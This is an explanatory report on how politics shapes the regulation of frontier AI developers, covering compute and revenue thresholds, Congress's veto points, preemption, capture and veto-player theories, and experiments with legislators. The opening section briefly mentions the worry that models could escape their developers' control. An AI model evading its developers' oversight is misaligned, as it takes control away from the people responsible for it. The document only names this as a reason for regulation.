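# Political determinants of how governments regulate frontier AI developers

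## Who regulates frontier AI developers, and by what steps

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Governments regulate these firms largely out of concern that their models could help people build weapons or attack computer systems, or could escape their developers' control. The European Union has a general law on AI. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, but Congress had passed none by the autumn of 2026.

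The same companies sell much the same models in all these places, so the technology alone cannot explain the differences. Political determinants partly explain them. These are features of politics, rather than of the technology or its risks, that change whether or how governments regulate a developer. They include legislative procedure, money, public attention and a firm's standing with the party in power.

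### How laws pick out the firms they cover

Most frontier AI laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a starting point for deciding whom to regulate. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, so a fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. California's threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

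The compute test is easy to apply because a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training. But the test has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, when the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) took 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining compute usually produced a stronger model. Developers now also make models much stronger through later stages of training and through distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations.

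The problem now also affects leading models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification from the company that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A developer with even one model above 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer in California. But the state requires a transparency report only for frontier models, so a leading model below that threshold can be released without one.

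Legislators also use developers' finances to decide which rules apply to them. California reserves its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for a "large frontier developer", meaning one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that two members introduced in July, sets a "large" tier at more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Its "very large" tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period.

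Whether a law measures revenue or spending affects which developers it covers. New York's legislature first passed a test based on compute costs. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives the thresholds as more than $5 million on a single model and more than $100 million in total. The final law uses California's $500 million revenue test. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the earlier version was broader because most AI developers do not yet have significant revenue. A spending test would cover a laboratory that spends billions before it sells much, but a revenue test would not.

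Laws can also define whom they cover by type of organisation. New York excludes colleges and universities engaged in academic research. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and regulate mainly the company rather than the model, as in banking and insurance. Their sample wording covers any entity that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They concede that a firm might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, though they think courts have tools to prevent this. They also concede that if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller firms, the approach would miss those firms' models.

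The power to update the definitions is also political, because it affects which firms are regulated. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year starting in 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by rule, but not lower them. The executive branch could therefore exempt firms without a vote in Congress, but Congress would have to act to cover more firms.

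### The instruments

Passing a law is only one way to regulate a company. The table shows how the main instruments work in the United States.

| Instrument | Who decides | How fast | Can it single out one firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislature, with the president or governor | Months to years | Rarely; the Constitution bars Congress and the states from punishing a named party by statute |
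| Agency rule | An agency, using power from a statute | Usually a year or more | Seldom; a rule normally covers a class of firms |
| Enforcement | An attorney general or regulator, then the courts | Days to open an inquiry, months or years to reach a penalty | Yes, every case concerns particular firms |
| Procurement condition | The department that buys the product | Days to months | Yes, through the terms or cancellation of a contract |
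| Export control | Mainly the Commerce Department | At once, if officials choose | Yes, by a letter to one company |
| Security designation | The head of a department, under existing law | Days to weeks | Yes, that is its purpose |
| Voluntary commitment | The government and the firm together | Days to months | Yes, but the firm can refuse |

The instruments at the top of the table are slow and usually apply to companies in general. Those lower down are mostly quick, and the executive branch can apply them to a single company without a legislature's approval. Legislatures sometimes single out a company too. Congress named TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in a 2024 law, which the Supreme Court upheld.

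*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the set procedure by which agencies make rules. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone and must consider them before it issues the final version. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency skipped a step or did not give adequate reasons. Even a fast rule takes time. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

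Governments can impose or withdraw export controls quickly. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 put controls on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Trump administration dropped it within months, both without a vote in Congress. Departments can also use existing powers to make security designations, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026. Voluntary commitments have no legal force of their own, but a firm may not feel entirely free to decline one if it expects the government to use one of these other instruments.

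### The path of a bill through Congress

A veto point is a stage at which one person or body can stop a measure. The US Congress has many of them, and the FRONTIER Act shows the first few.

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced HB9925 in the House with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on July 23, 2026, and it was still waiting there in September. A committee's chair largely decides which bills get time, and most bills never get past committee, so sending a bill to two committees can create two veto points.

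If the chair takes up a bill, the committee may hold a hearing, where members question witnesses. A hearing is a form of regulatory attention, meaning the time and effort that officials give to a firm or issue, and it often leads to no law. At the next stage, markup, members debate the text line by line, vote on amendments and decide whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Much of the detailed bargaining happens around markup, because changing one definition can exempt a group of companies.

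The next step is a floor vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders control the schedule, and most bills need only a simple majority to pass. A majority of members can force a vote against the leaders' wishes by signing a discharge petition, but these petitions seldom succeed.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. The final vote takes a simple majority, but ending debate normally takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a bill. One party rarely holds 60 seats, so a law on AI generally needs votes from both parties. The Senate can skip this process by unanimous consent, which is quick for uncontroversial measures, but a single objection blocks that route. Budget bills can pass by a simple majority under a special procedure, but Senate rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget.

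The House and Senate must then agree on identical wording, and the president can sign the bill or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bills lapse if they have not become law when a Congress ends, and the current one ends in January 2027. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, September 2026) reported that Congress could plausibly pass only a weak measure on electricity costs before the November elections.

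States have committees and vetoes as well, but California and New York do not require a supermajority to end debate on ordinary bills. Bargaining in these states often happens when the governor is deciding whether to sign a bill. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's frontier AI law in December 2025 after securing the legislature's agreement to amend it. Her stated reason, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the law close to California's and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules and enforce them.

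### Preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can also expressly bar states from regulating a subject. Both are forms of preemption. Some federal laws set only a minimum standard and let states go further. Others set a maximum, or override state rules and replace them with little federal regulation.

Preemption matters a great deal because the states acted first. Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026, and was the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as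 examples of what the preemption clause targets. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules on how people use AI. An earlier draft from the same two members would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would combine preemption with a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

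A vote for a federal AI bill can therefore be a vote for more regulation or for less, depending on which state laws the bill would replace. The sponsors present a single standard as a benefit in itself, and a company subject to three sets of state rules has reason to agree. But a supporter of strict state laws may prefer no federal bill to one with a weak standard and broad preemption.

### Parliamentary systems and the European Union

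In a parliamentary system such as the United Kingdom's, the government normally has a majority in the lower house, so a bill usually passes once ministers agree on it. The hard bargaining happens earlier, inside government. The upper house can revise most British bills and delay them by about a year, but it cannot block them permanently. Interest groups therefore have fewer places to stop a measure.

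The EU divides lawmaking power among three bodies. The Commission, its executive body, has almost sole power to propose laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must both approve them. Most Council votes need the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. In practice, the three bodies settle many of the details in closed negotiations.

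### From procedural to politicised regulation

Procedural regulation follows public steps, such as a bill, a hearing, a vote, a rule and court review, and applies to every firm that meets a stated test. In politicised regulation, officials treat a firm according to its relations with those in power. Most measures fall between these two extremes, in democracies and autocracies alike. A firm's political alignment is how closely its leaders, donations, public positions and conduct match the preferences of the governing party or faction. Regulation is more politicised when this alignment better predicts how officials treat the firm.

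Outsiders can check for some signs of whether a regulatory action is procedural or politicised. Near the procedural end, the test exists before anyone applies it, officials give written reasons that refer to it, and the firm can respond and appeal to a court. Rivals that behave the same way get the same treatment. Near the politicised end, officials may act after a public quarrel and complain about the firm's opinions or donations. They leave competitors with similar products alone, and may ease the pressure after a concession unrelated to the supposed risk. None of these signs is conclusive, since a regulator with a small staff has to start with one firm, and the timing may be a coincidence.

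A measure can target a single firm without being politicised. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend one developer's model, but only with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless a new finding supported its renewal. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. A faster provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days, so procedural safeguards would be weakest at the start. Rules written in general terms can still treat companies unequally, since legislators can set a threshold with a particular company in mind.

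### Telling influence from coincidence

Companies lobby on nearly all of these measures, and some laws come out the way a company wanted. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's own efforts steer regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry. Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish capture. Officials may have wanted the same rule for their own reasons.

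Direct documentary evidence shows that objections changed the text of California's law. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the bill's authors narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. These changes are weaker evidence of any one firm's influence. Google and OpenAI earn far more than either revenue figure, so the higher threshold helped smaller companies, while dropping the audit requirement helped Google and OpenAI as well.

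Developers' influence on regulation is even harder to infer from outcomes when developers disagree. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. Whatever the state decides will probably please at least one large developer, even if legislators ignore them all.

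Official acknowledgement is also a poor measure of influence. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments to build a record that will stand up in court. Influence can also leave no record, because a legislator who expects a fight with a large company may weaken a bill before anyone lobbies, or never introduce it. Firms also endorse bills they expect to pass anyway, which makes them look more powerful than they are.

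Better evidence of influence compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A dated request followed by a matching change in the next draft provides some evidence, especially if other groups wanted something different. An experiment that randomly selects which legislators receive a message can provide stronger evidence, but it usually measures a reply or a stated opinion rather than the text of a law.

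## What theories of regulatory politics predict

Economists and political scientists have tried for decades to explain why governments regulate some industries heavily and leave others mostly alone. Most of their theories predate modern AI and are based on American cases. Some treat organised interests as the main cause, while others emphasise public attention or the number of people who can block a change. These theories yield testable predictions about how governments will regulate frontier AI developers.

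### Regulation as a prize for organised groups

*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) treats regulation as a good that industries demand and political parties supply. A government can compel people to act, which no company can. An industry can seek four main benefits from that power: subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices. The paper's best-known claim is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its interests.

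Industries often ask for rules instead of cash, even though cash looks like the simplest of these benefits. Stigler's example was the limit on oil imports, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with half that sum in cash if they had not had to share it with every company that later entered the business. Import quotas protected existing refiners. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might gain more from a licence that rivals struggle to get than from a grant open to all of them.

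Voters put up with favours to industry because a measure such as an import quota costs each household too little to be worth studying, while the industry has a great deal at stake. Politicians supply these favours because parties need votes and money, and an industry can offer both. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries gains ten well-funded opponents and little thanks from the public.

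Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Limits were tighter where few farms had trucks, where rail journeys were on average short enough for trucks to compete, and where roads were poor. These three factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed loads of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railway. A second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, gave weaker support. More than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust.

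Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) replaced the single winner with a politician who balances several groups. Suppose the politician sets a price p, which gives the industry a profit of π(p). Political support, M, rises with the industry's profit and falls as consumers pay more. The price that maximises support satisfies

M_p + M_π × π′(p) = 0

where M_p is the support lost when the price rises slightly (a negative number), M_π is the support gained from slightly more profit, and π′(p) is the extra profit from a slightly higher price. Since M_p is negative and M_π is positive, π′(p) must be positive. Profit would still be rising at the chosen price, so the price is lower than a monopolist would charge. The industry gets much of what it wants but not everything, because the last bit of profit would cost the politician more support than it brought in. A politician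 who needs both AI developers and worried voters would, on this account, tend to pass a diluted law.

Becker's (1983) *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* gave more weight to the groups that pay for a policy. If a policy gives an industry $100, everyone else has some reason to resist it when it costs them $110, and much more when waste raises that cost to $160. Becker therefore expected wasteful favours to meet stronger opposition, and thought competition between groups could also lead governments to correct market failures. A rule that protected one AI developer by making models far more expensive would antagonise the many businesses that buy them.

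These theories conflict on which companies within an industry gain. Stigler found that small firms do better in politics than in the market, since they have votes and sympathy. For example, the government let the smallest oil refiners import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. But safety rules with high fixed costs favour large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from Peltzman's later work: large drug companies can more easily afford the trials required by the US Food and Drug Administration than small innovators can, and many smaller banks closed after the 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms raised compliance costs. Frontier AI laws show both patterns. Their thresholds exempt small developers, but a company just above the threshold has to meet duties that Google can afford much more easily.

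Stigler's name is almost synonymous with regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in the 1971 article. The most common objection is that he claimed too much. An essay in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists this first among the article's five main weaknesses. Stigler acknowledged that some regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurts the regulated industry, but he called these cases exceptions that the same theory could explain. A theory that can explain both favourable and harmful rules after the fact is hard to test unless it specifies in advance which groups will win.

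### Who is organised, and who pays

The political scientist James Q. Wilson proposed four types of regulation in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection of studies of nine regulatory programmes. According to DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982), Wilson found capture theory much too simple and sorted regulation by whom it burdens and whom it benefits. The table applies his four types to AI.

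| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name for the politics | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group | The public | Entrepreneurial | Safety duties for a few frontier developers |
| The public | A small group | Client | A tax break for data centres |
| A small group | Another small group | Interest-group | Copyright rules that set publishers against developers |
| The public | The public | Majoritarian | AI education in state schools, funded by general taxes |

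Capture is most likely in client politics, because only the beneficiaries have a strong reason to organise. Safety laws for frontier developers belong to entrepreneurial politics, where the companies that pay are organised and the public that benefits is not. Such laws usually need a politician or campaigner who can mobilise the public, often after a scandal or disaster. The beneficiaries of AI safety are especially hard to organise because they do not yet know who they are. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter of the textbook *The Political Analyst's Toolkit*, makes this point about future victims of gun violence. The chapter adds that politicians may still protect an unorganised public if they expect voters to blame them later.

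DeLong relays a serious problem that the legal scholar Peter Schuck raised for Wilson's types: often no one knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit. This applies strongly to AI, where someone who expects a catastrophe sees a safety law as protection for everyone, while someone who considers the risk remote may see the same law as a favour to large incumbents. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* adds that politics determines who bears the costs, as when California's legislators raised their bill's revenue threshold. The textbook therefore classifies issues by which side has an effective organisation, though this can also change during a campaign.

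Wilson also thought that officials have motives of their own, and that many care most about avoiding a disaster they would be blamed for. DeLong explains that a drug regulator worries more about approving a harmful drug than about delaying one that would have saved lives. The US airline regulator of the time worried more about a major carrier going bankrupt than about high fares. An AI regulator might be strict if it feared blame for an attack that a model had made possible, or lenient if it feared blame for the failure of a leading national company.

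### When officials pay attention

Legislators cannot monitor everything agencies do, so they have to choose how to look for problems. *Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2021) describes two methods that the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished in 1984. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress on its own initiative examines a sample of what agencies do, as in annual budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens, companies and campaign groups notice problems and complain to agencies, courts or Congress. The manual's examples of fire alarm oversight include Congress's response in 2014 after journalists and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for medical care.

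McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer "fire alarms" to "police patrols", because other people do the searching and legislators can take credit for fixing a problem that voters care about. Their theory concerns Congress's supervision of agencies, but the distinction also fits laws on AI companies. California's requirements to report safety incidents and its protections for whistleblowers work as alarms. Regular independent audits, which Illinois requires, are closer to patrols.

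Alarms work best when someone outside the company can see the harm, but a dangerous capability inside an unreleased model may be visible only to the company's staff. Well-funded groups can also raise alarms more easily than others. The theory also has trouble explaining why congressional committees carry out so much routine oversight without a particular complaint to prompt it.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, described three largely separate processes: problems gain or lose attention, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood and control of government change. A major new policy becomes likely when an advocate connects all three during a short "policy window". A serious AI incident could open such a window, but no law would follow if no workable proposal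 were ready or if those in power opposed the available one.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explained why policy can change suddenly after long periods of stability. While an industry has a good public image, a small circle of companies, officials and sympathetic committees can control policy towards it. If the image worsens, critics take the issue to other committees, the courts or the states, and each new dispute attracts more attention. One of their main cases was American nuclear power. Criticism of its safety had spread by the early 1970s, and the industry had lost much of its political protection before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. People may therefore credit an accident with a change that was already well under way. In AI policy, critics have been able to turn to state legislatures as an alternative to Congress.

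Both accounts explain a burst of attention afterwards better than they predict when the next one will come. Kingdon's theory is also hard to test, because an analyst can usually find a problem, a proposal and a political opening once a law has passed. A fair test would have to include incidents that opened no policy window.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on hostile company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when salience was low, meaning that few voters noticed or cared. Politicians then had little to gain by mastering a technical subject and tended to defer to managers' expertise. When salience rose, politicians had more reason to compete for voters' approval, and business lobbying had less influence.

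For AI, public attention to a particular provision may matter more than attention to the subject as a whole. Voters may follow an argument about whether to regulate AI without noticing how a bill defines a "large" developer. Culpepper's account would then predict that developers lose some public arguments and still obtain favourable definitions. The main objection is that how much attention an issue gets depends partly on business power. Companies try to keep contentious issues out of the news, and may put their effort into quiet disputes they expect to win. A high success rate on obscure provisions could therefore reflect which disputes companies choose.

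### How veto players limit change

Even an organised group with public support can lose if one opponent can stop a bill. George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) defines veto players as the people or bodies who must all agree before policy can change. Change becomes harder as their number grows or their preferences move further apart. But on a single issue, an extra veto player whose view falls between those of the others makes no difference, because it will accept any change that both extremes accept.

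Suppose, for example, that every possible federal AI law has a strictness from 0 to 10, and that having no law counts as 0. Each actor has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Someone whose ideal point is 2 prefers a bill at 3 to no law, because the bill is one step away and no law is two steps away, but prefers no law to a bill at 5. In general, an actor prefers a bill to no law if the bill's strictness is less than twice the actor's ideal point.

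Suppose a committee chair is at 2, the president is at 1, and both chambers would pass whatever the chair sends them. The chair would accept bills below 4, but the president would sign only bills below 2, so the chair sends a bill just below 2 and it becomes law. Now suppose an election produces a new chair at 7, who would accept any bill on the scale. The president would still sign only bills below 2, so the new chair also sends a bill just below 2, and the resulting law is the same.

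The result is different if a two-thirds majority in each chamber can override a veto. Suppose the most reluctant member needed for an override is at 3, and so supports bills below 6. Then the chair's own view matters.

| Chair's ideal point | Can Congress override a veto? | Bills that can become law | Bill the chair would send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | Below 2 | Just below 2 |
| 7 | No | Below 2 | Just below 2 |
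| 2 | Yes, for bills below 6 | Below 4 | 2 |
| 7 | Yes, for bills below 6 | Below 6 | Just below 6 |

Adding preemption as a second issue makes a trade possible even without an override. Suppose the president wants to override state AI laws and would accept a federal law three steps further from the president's ideal to achieve that. The chair at 7 dislikes preemption as much as two steps in the wrong direction. Consider a bill with a strictness of 4.5 that includes preemption:

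- For the president, the bill is 3.5 steps from the ideal, and preemption makes up for 3 of them. The net loss is 0.5, compared with a loss of 1 if there is no law.
- For the chair, the bill is 2.5 steps from the ideal, and preemption adds 2. The total loss is 4.5, compared with 7 for no law and just over 5 for the best bill without preemption.

Both prefer this bill to anything they could get by bargaining over strictness alone, and the same is true of any bill between 4 and 5 that includes preemption. A chair at 2 who disliked preemption equally would reject every such bill. Even if the bill matched this chair's ideal strictness, preemption would make it two steps worse, which is as bad as having no law. Replacing the chair therefore matters once preemption is part of the bargain, because a chair who badly wants a strict law has more reason to accept preemption to get it.

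Real bargains also depend on whether each side trusts the other's concession to last. A chair who accepts permanent preemption takes a risk if officials can later weaken the federal standard, as the Commerce Department could by raising the FRONTIER Act's thresholds.

The theory's main limitation is that analysts seldom know the veto players' preferences in advance. If they infer a chair's preferences from the bills the chair blocked, the explanation becomes circular. Many legislators may have no settled view of AI, so a hearing or a conversation could change their position. The theory also does not imply that regulation will be weak in countries with few veto players. A British government with a secure majority could adopt a strict law quickly, and a later one could repeal it just as quickly.

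Tsebelis also concluded that agencies and courts have more freedom where lawmakers find it hard to agree on a new law, because the legislature cannot easily overrule them. In the United States, the same veto points that slow an AI statute make it difficult for Congress to reverse the president's use of contracts or export controls.

### Governments competing over AI rules

The theories above concern politics within one country, but developers can move staff, computing or product launches to another. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade the rules, and the government either tolerates evasion or enforces the rules more strongly. A company can then leave the market. The possible results are no regulation, compliance, partial evasion and withdrawal.

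Whether a company complies with a rule depends on how likely it thinks the government is to enforce it, so a strict law with weak enforcement may change little. In an invented example, a market is worth 10 to a company and compliance costs 4, leaving 6. Evasion costs 1 if the government tolerates it, leaving 9, and 8 if the government enforces the rules, leaving 2. If q is the probability of enforcement, evasion is worth 9 − 7q on average. The company does better by complying when that is less than 6, or when q is above 3/7 (about 43%).

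Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes when many governments regulate at once. Countries might keep different rules that companies can manage, or harmonise them through agreements. One large market might set the standard for others because companies prefer to build a single product, which is known as the "Brussels effect". Or rules might differ so much that companies must build separate products or abandon some countries. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) describes the underlying trade-off as one between arbitrage, where companies exploit the most lenient rules, and fragmentation, where differences between countries raise costs for everyone. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation in the near term, with some harmonisation among countries that share interests. They doubt that the EU will set a global standard, since Meta and Apple have already delayed or withheld AI products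 in Europe.

Their framework, which they call stylised, mostly lists possible outcomes, and it would need estimates of costs and benefits to predict which will occur. It also mostly treats each country as a single player with one set of interests, though predicting how a government will act internationally requires knowing who can block it at home. Lancieri and colleagues cited a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation as a sign that the United States was siding with its AI industry, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

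### The public-choice case against a central regulator

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that if organised groups compete to control regulation, creating a powerful AI agency may give them more to gain from controlling it. The argument draws on public choice, a branch of economics that studies how officials, politicians and lobbyists respond to incentives.

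Ball accepts that AI companies could capture a regulator, partly because officials would depend on the companies' technical knowledge. But he notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and he worries more about groups with reason to fear competition from AI, such as doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies. A single agency with broad powers would give these groups one place to seek restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI system's work. Wilson made a related point, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), that if airlines try to capture their regulator, professors will presumably try to capture the agency that funds science. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly instead of passing them to an agency that appears to be purely technical.

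He adds practical objections. Government agencies tend to adopt new technology slowly, and Congress may underfund them. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has outdated computer systems and too little money, even though both parties support its work. Developers may also hesitate to share sensitive safety information with an agency that could later use it against them.

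Under Ball's alternative, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers who chose to take part. A developer that met a certifier's standards would receive protection from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused its models. The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance.

That competition is also the proposal's greatest weakness, because a certifier can attract developers by being cheap and lenient. Credit-rating agencies, paid by the sellers of mortgage securities, similarly gave high ratings to many that failed in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Ball anticipates a race to the bottom and proposes safeguards, including government oversight of the certifiers. But the office that authorised and supervised them would be a single public body that companies and professional groups could lobby,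 so it could have the same problem that Ball identifies in a central regulator.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses the same reasoning to reach a different conclusion. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape any AI-specific law and officials to enforce it selectively, and would therefore rely mainly on general law, including tort liability. Ball opposes holding developers liable for customers' misuse, arguing that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. General law also has limits for frontier AI, because courts usually award damages after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost far more than a developer could pay. Public choice gives good reasons to distrust every regulator, but choosing between a public agency, a private certifier and a court requires evidence about how each behaves in practice.

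### Six predictions

Together, the theories support six predictions about frontier AI developers. Each could turn out to be wrong.

1. Incidents raise attention more reliably than they produce statutes. Officials can call a hearing within days, but a bill must still pass every veto point. Evidence against this would be a series of serious incidents that mostly led to binding laws within a year or two, or that officials mostly ignored.

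2. Industry shapes thresholds and details more than the basic decision to regulate. Developers have technical knowledge that legislators lack, and few voters read definitions. The prediction fails if definitions usually survive developers' objections, or if developers more often stop bills entirely than amend them.

3. Industry wins more when salience is low. If developers succeed just as often on provisions that receive heavy news coverage, Culpepper's account does not fit AI. The best test would follow the same provision as public attention rises or falls, since companies choose which disputes to enter.

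4. Research moves agendas and wording more than votes. In Kingdon's account, specialists supply the proposals that politicians take up, while party and constituency pressures do more to determine how legislators vote. Officials may also rely on research that the industry supplies, a problem known as information capture. Experiments in which evidence often changed legislators' votes would count against the prediction. So would hearings and bills that showed no sign of using research.

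5. Discretionary executive power makes treatment follow political alignment. An official who can act against one company without a new law faces fewer people who can object. To test this, researchers can compare companies that behaved similarly but had different relations with the governing party. Equal treatment would count against the prediction, as would finding just as much favouritism in statutes and general rules.

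6. Positions polarise once groups allied to each party take sides. In Stigler's account, parties depend on organised groups for votes and money, so legislators have reason to follow their party's allies. Before those groups commit themselves, members of the same party can disagree about AI at little cost. The prediction would be wrong if votes continued to cross party lines long after the groups had chosen opposing sides, or if the parties had divided before the groups did.

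## Experiments and surveys with legislators

Researchers have tested some of these ideas on legislators by sending them emails with randomly varied content or by surveying their opinions. Most of this work concerns AI in general rather than frontier developers, and much of it covers state and local politicians rather than members of Congress. The largest experiment and the most detailed survey of party differences both took place around the end of 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

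### Stories and expert information

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether stories about AI catch legislators' attention as well as technical information does. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, which is nearly all of them. Each office received one of six messages at random. The messages combined a theme, either technological competition or ethics, with one of three kinds of content:

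- a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error
- neutral, factual information about AI, with a fact sheet
- background on the think tank and a link to its website, which served as the control.

The emails also invited legislators to a webinar. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Schiff and Schiff concluded that the two worked equally well. Emails about ethics also drew as much engagement as emails about competition, among legislators of both parties.

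These increases are relative, so a 34% rise would turn a response rate of 3% into about 4%, or 30% into about 40%. Engagement was higher in states that had not yet passed a law on AI, and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, see this as a dilemma because the legislatures with the fewest resources arguably need outside information most.

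Clicks and replies do not show that a legislator supports regulation or will vote for it, since an opponent of AI rules may open a fact sheet to prepare a counterargument, and an aide may do the clicking. Experiments on other subjects suggest that a message can attract attention without persuading. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use policy, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails, in which personal stories seemed to attract more attention. But Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

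A short message may also have no effect on officials' views. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked a random group of local officials to think about children who might still be alive in 2100. These officials rated AI's long-term effect on the country 0.12 points higher on a five-point scale than other officials did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

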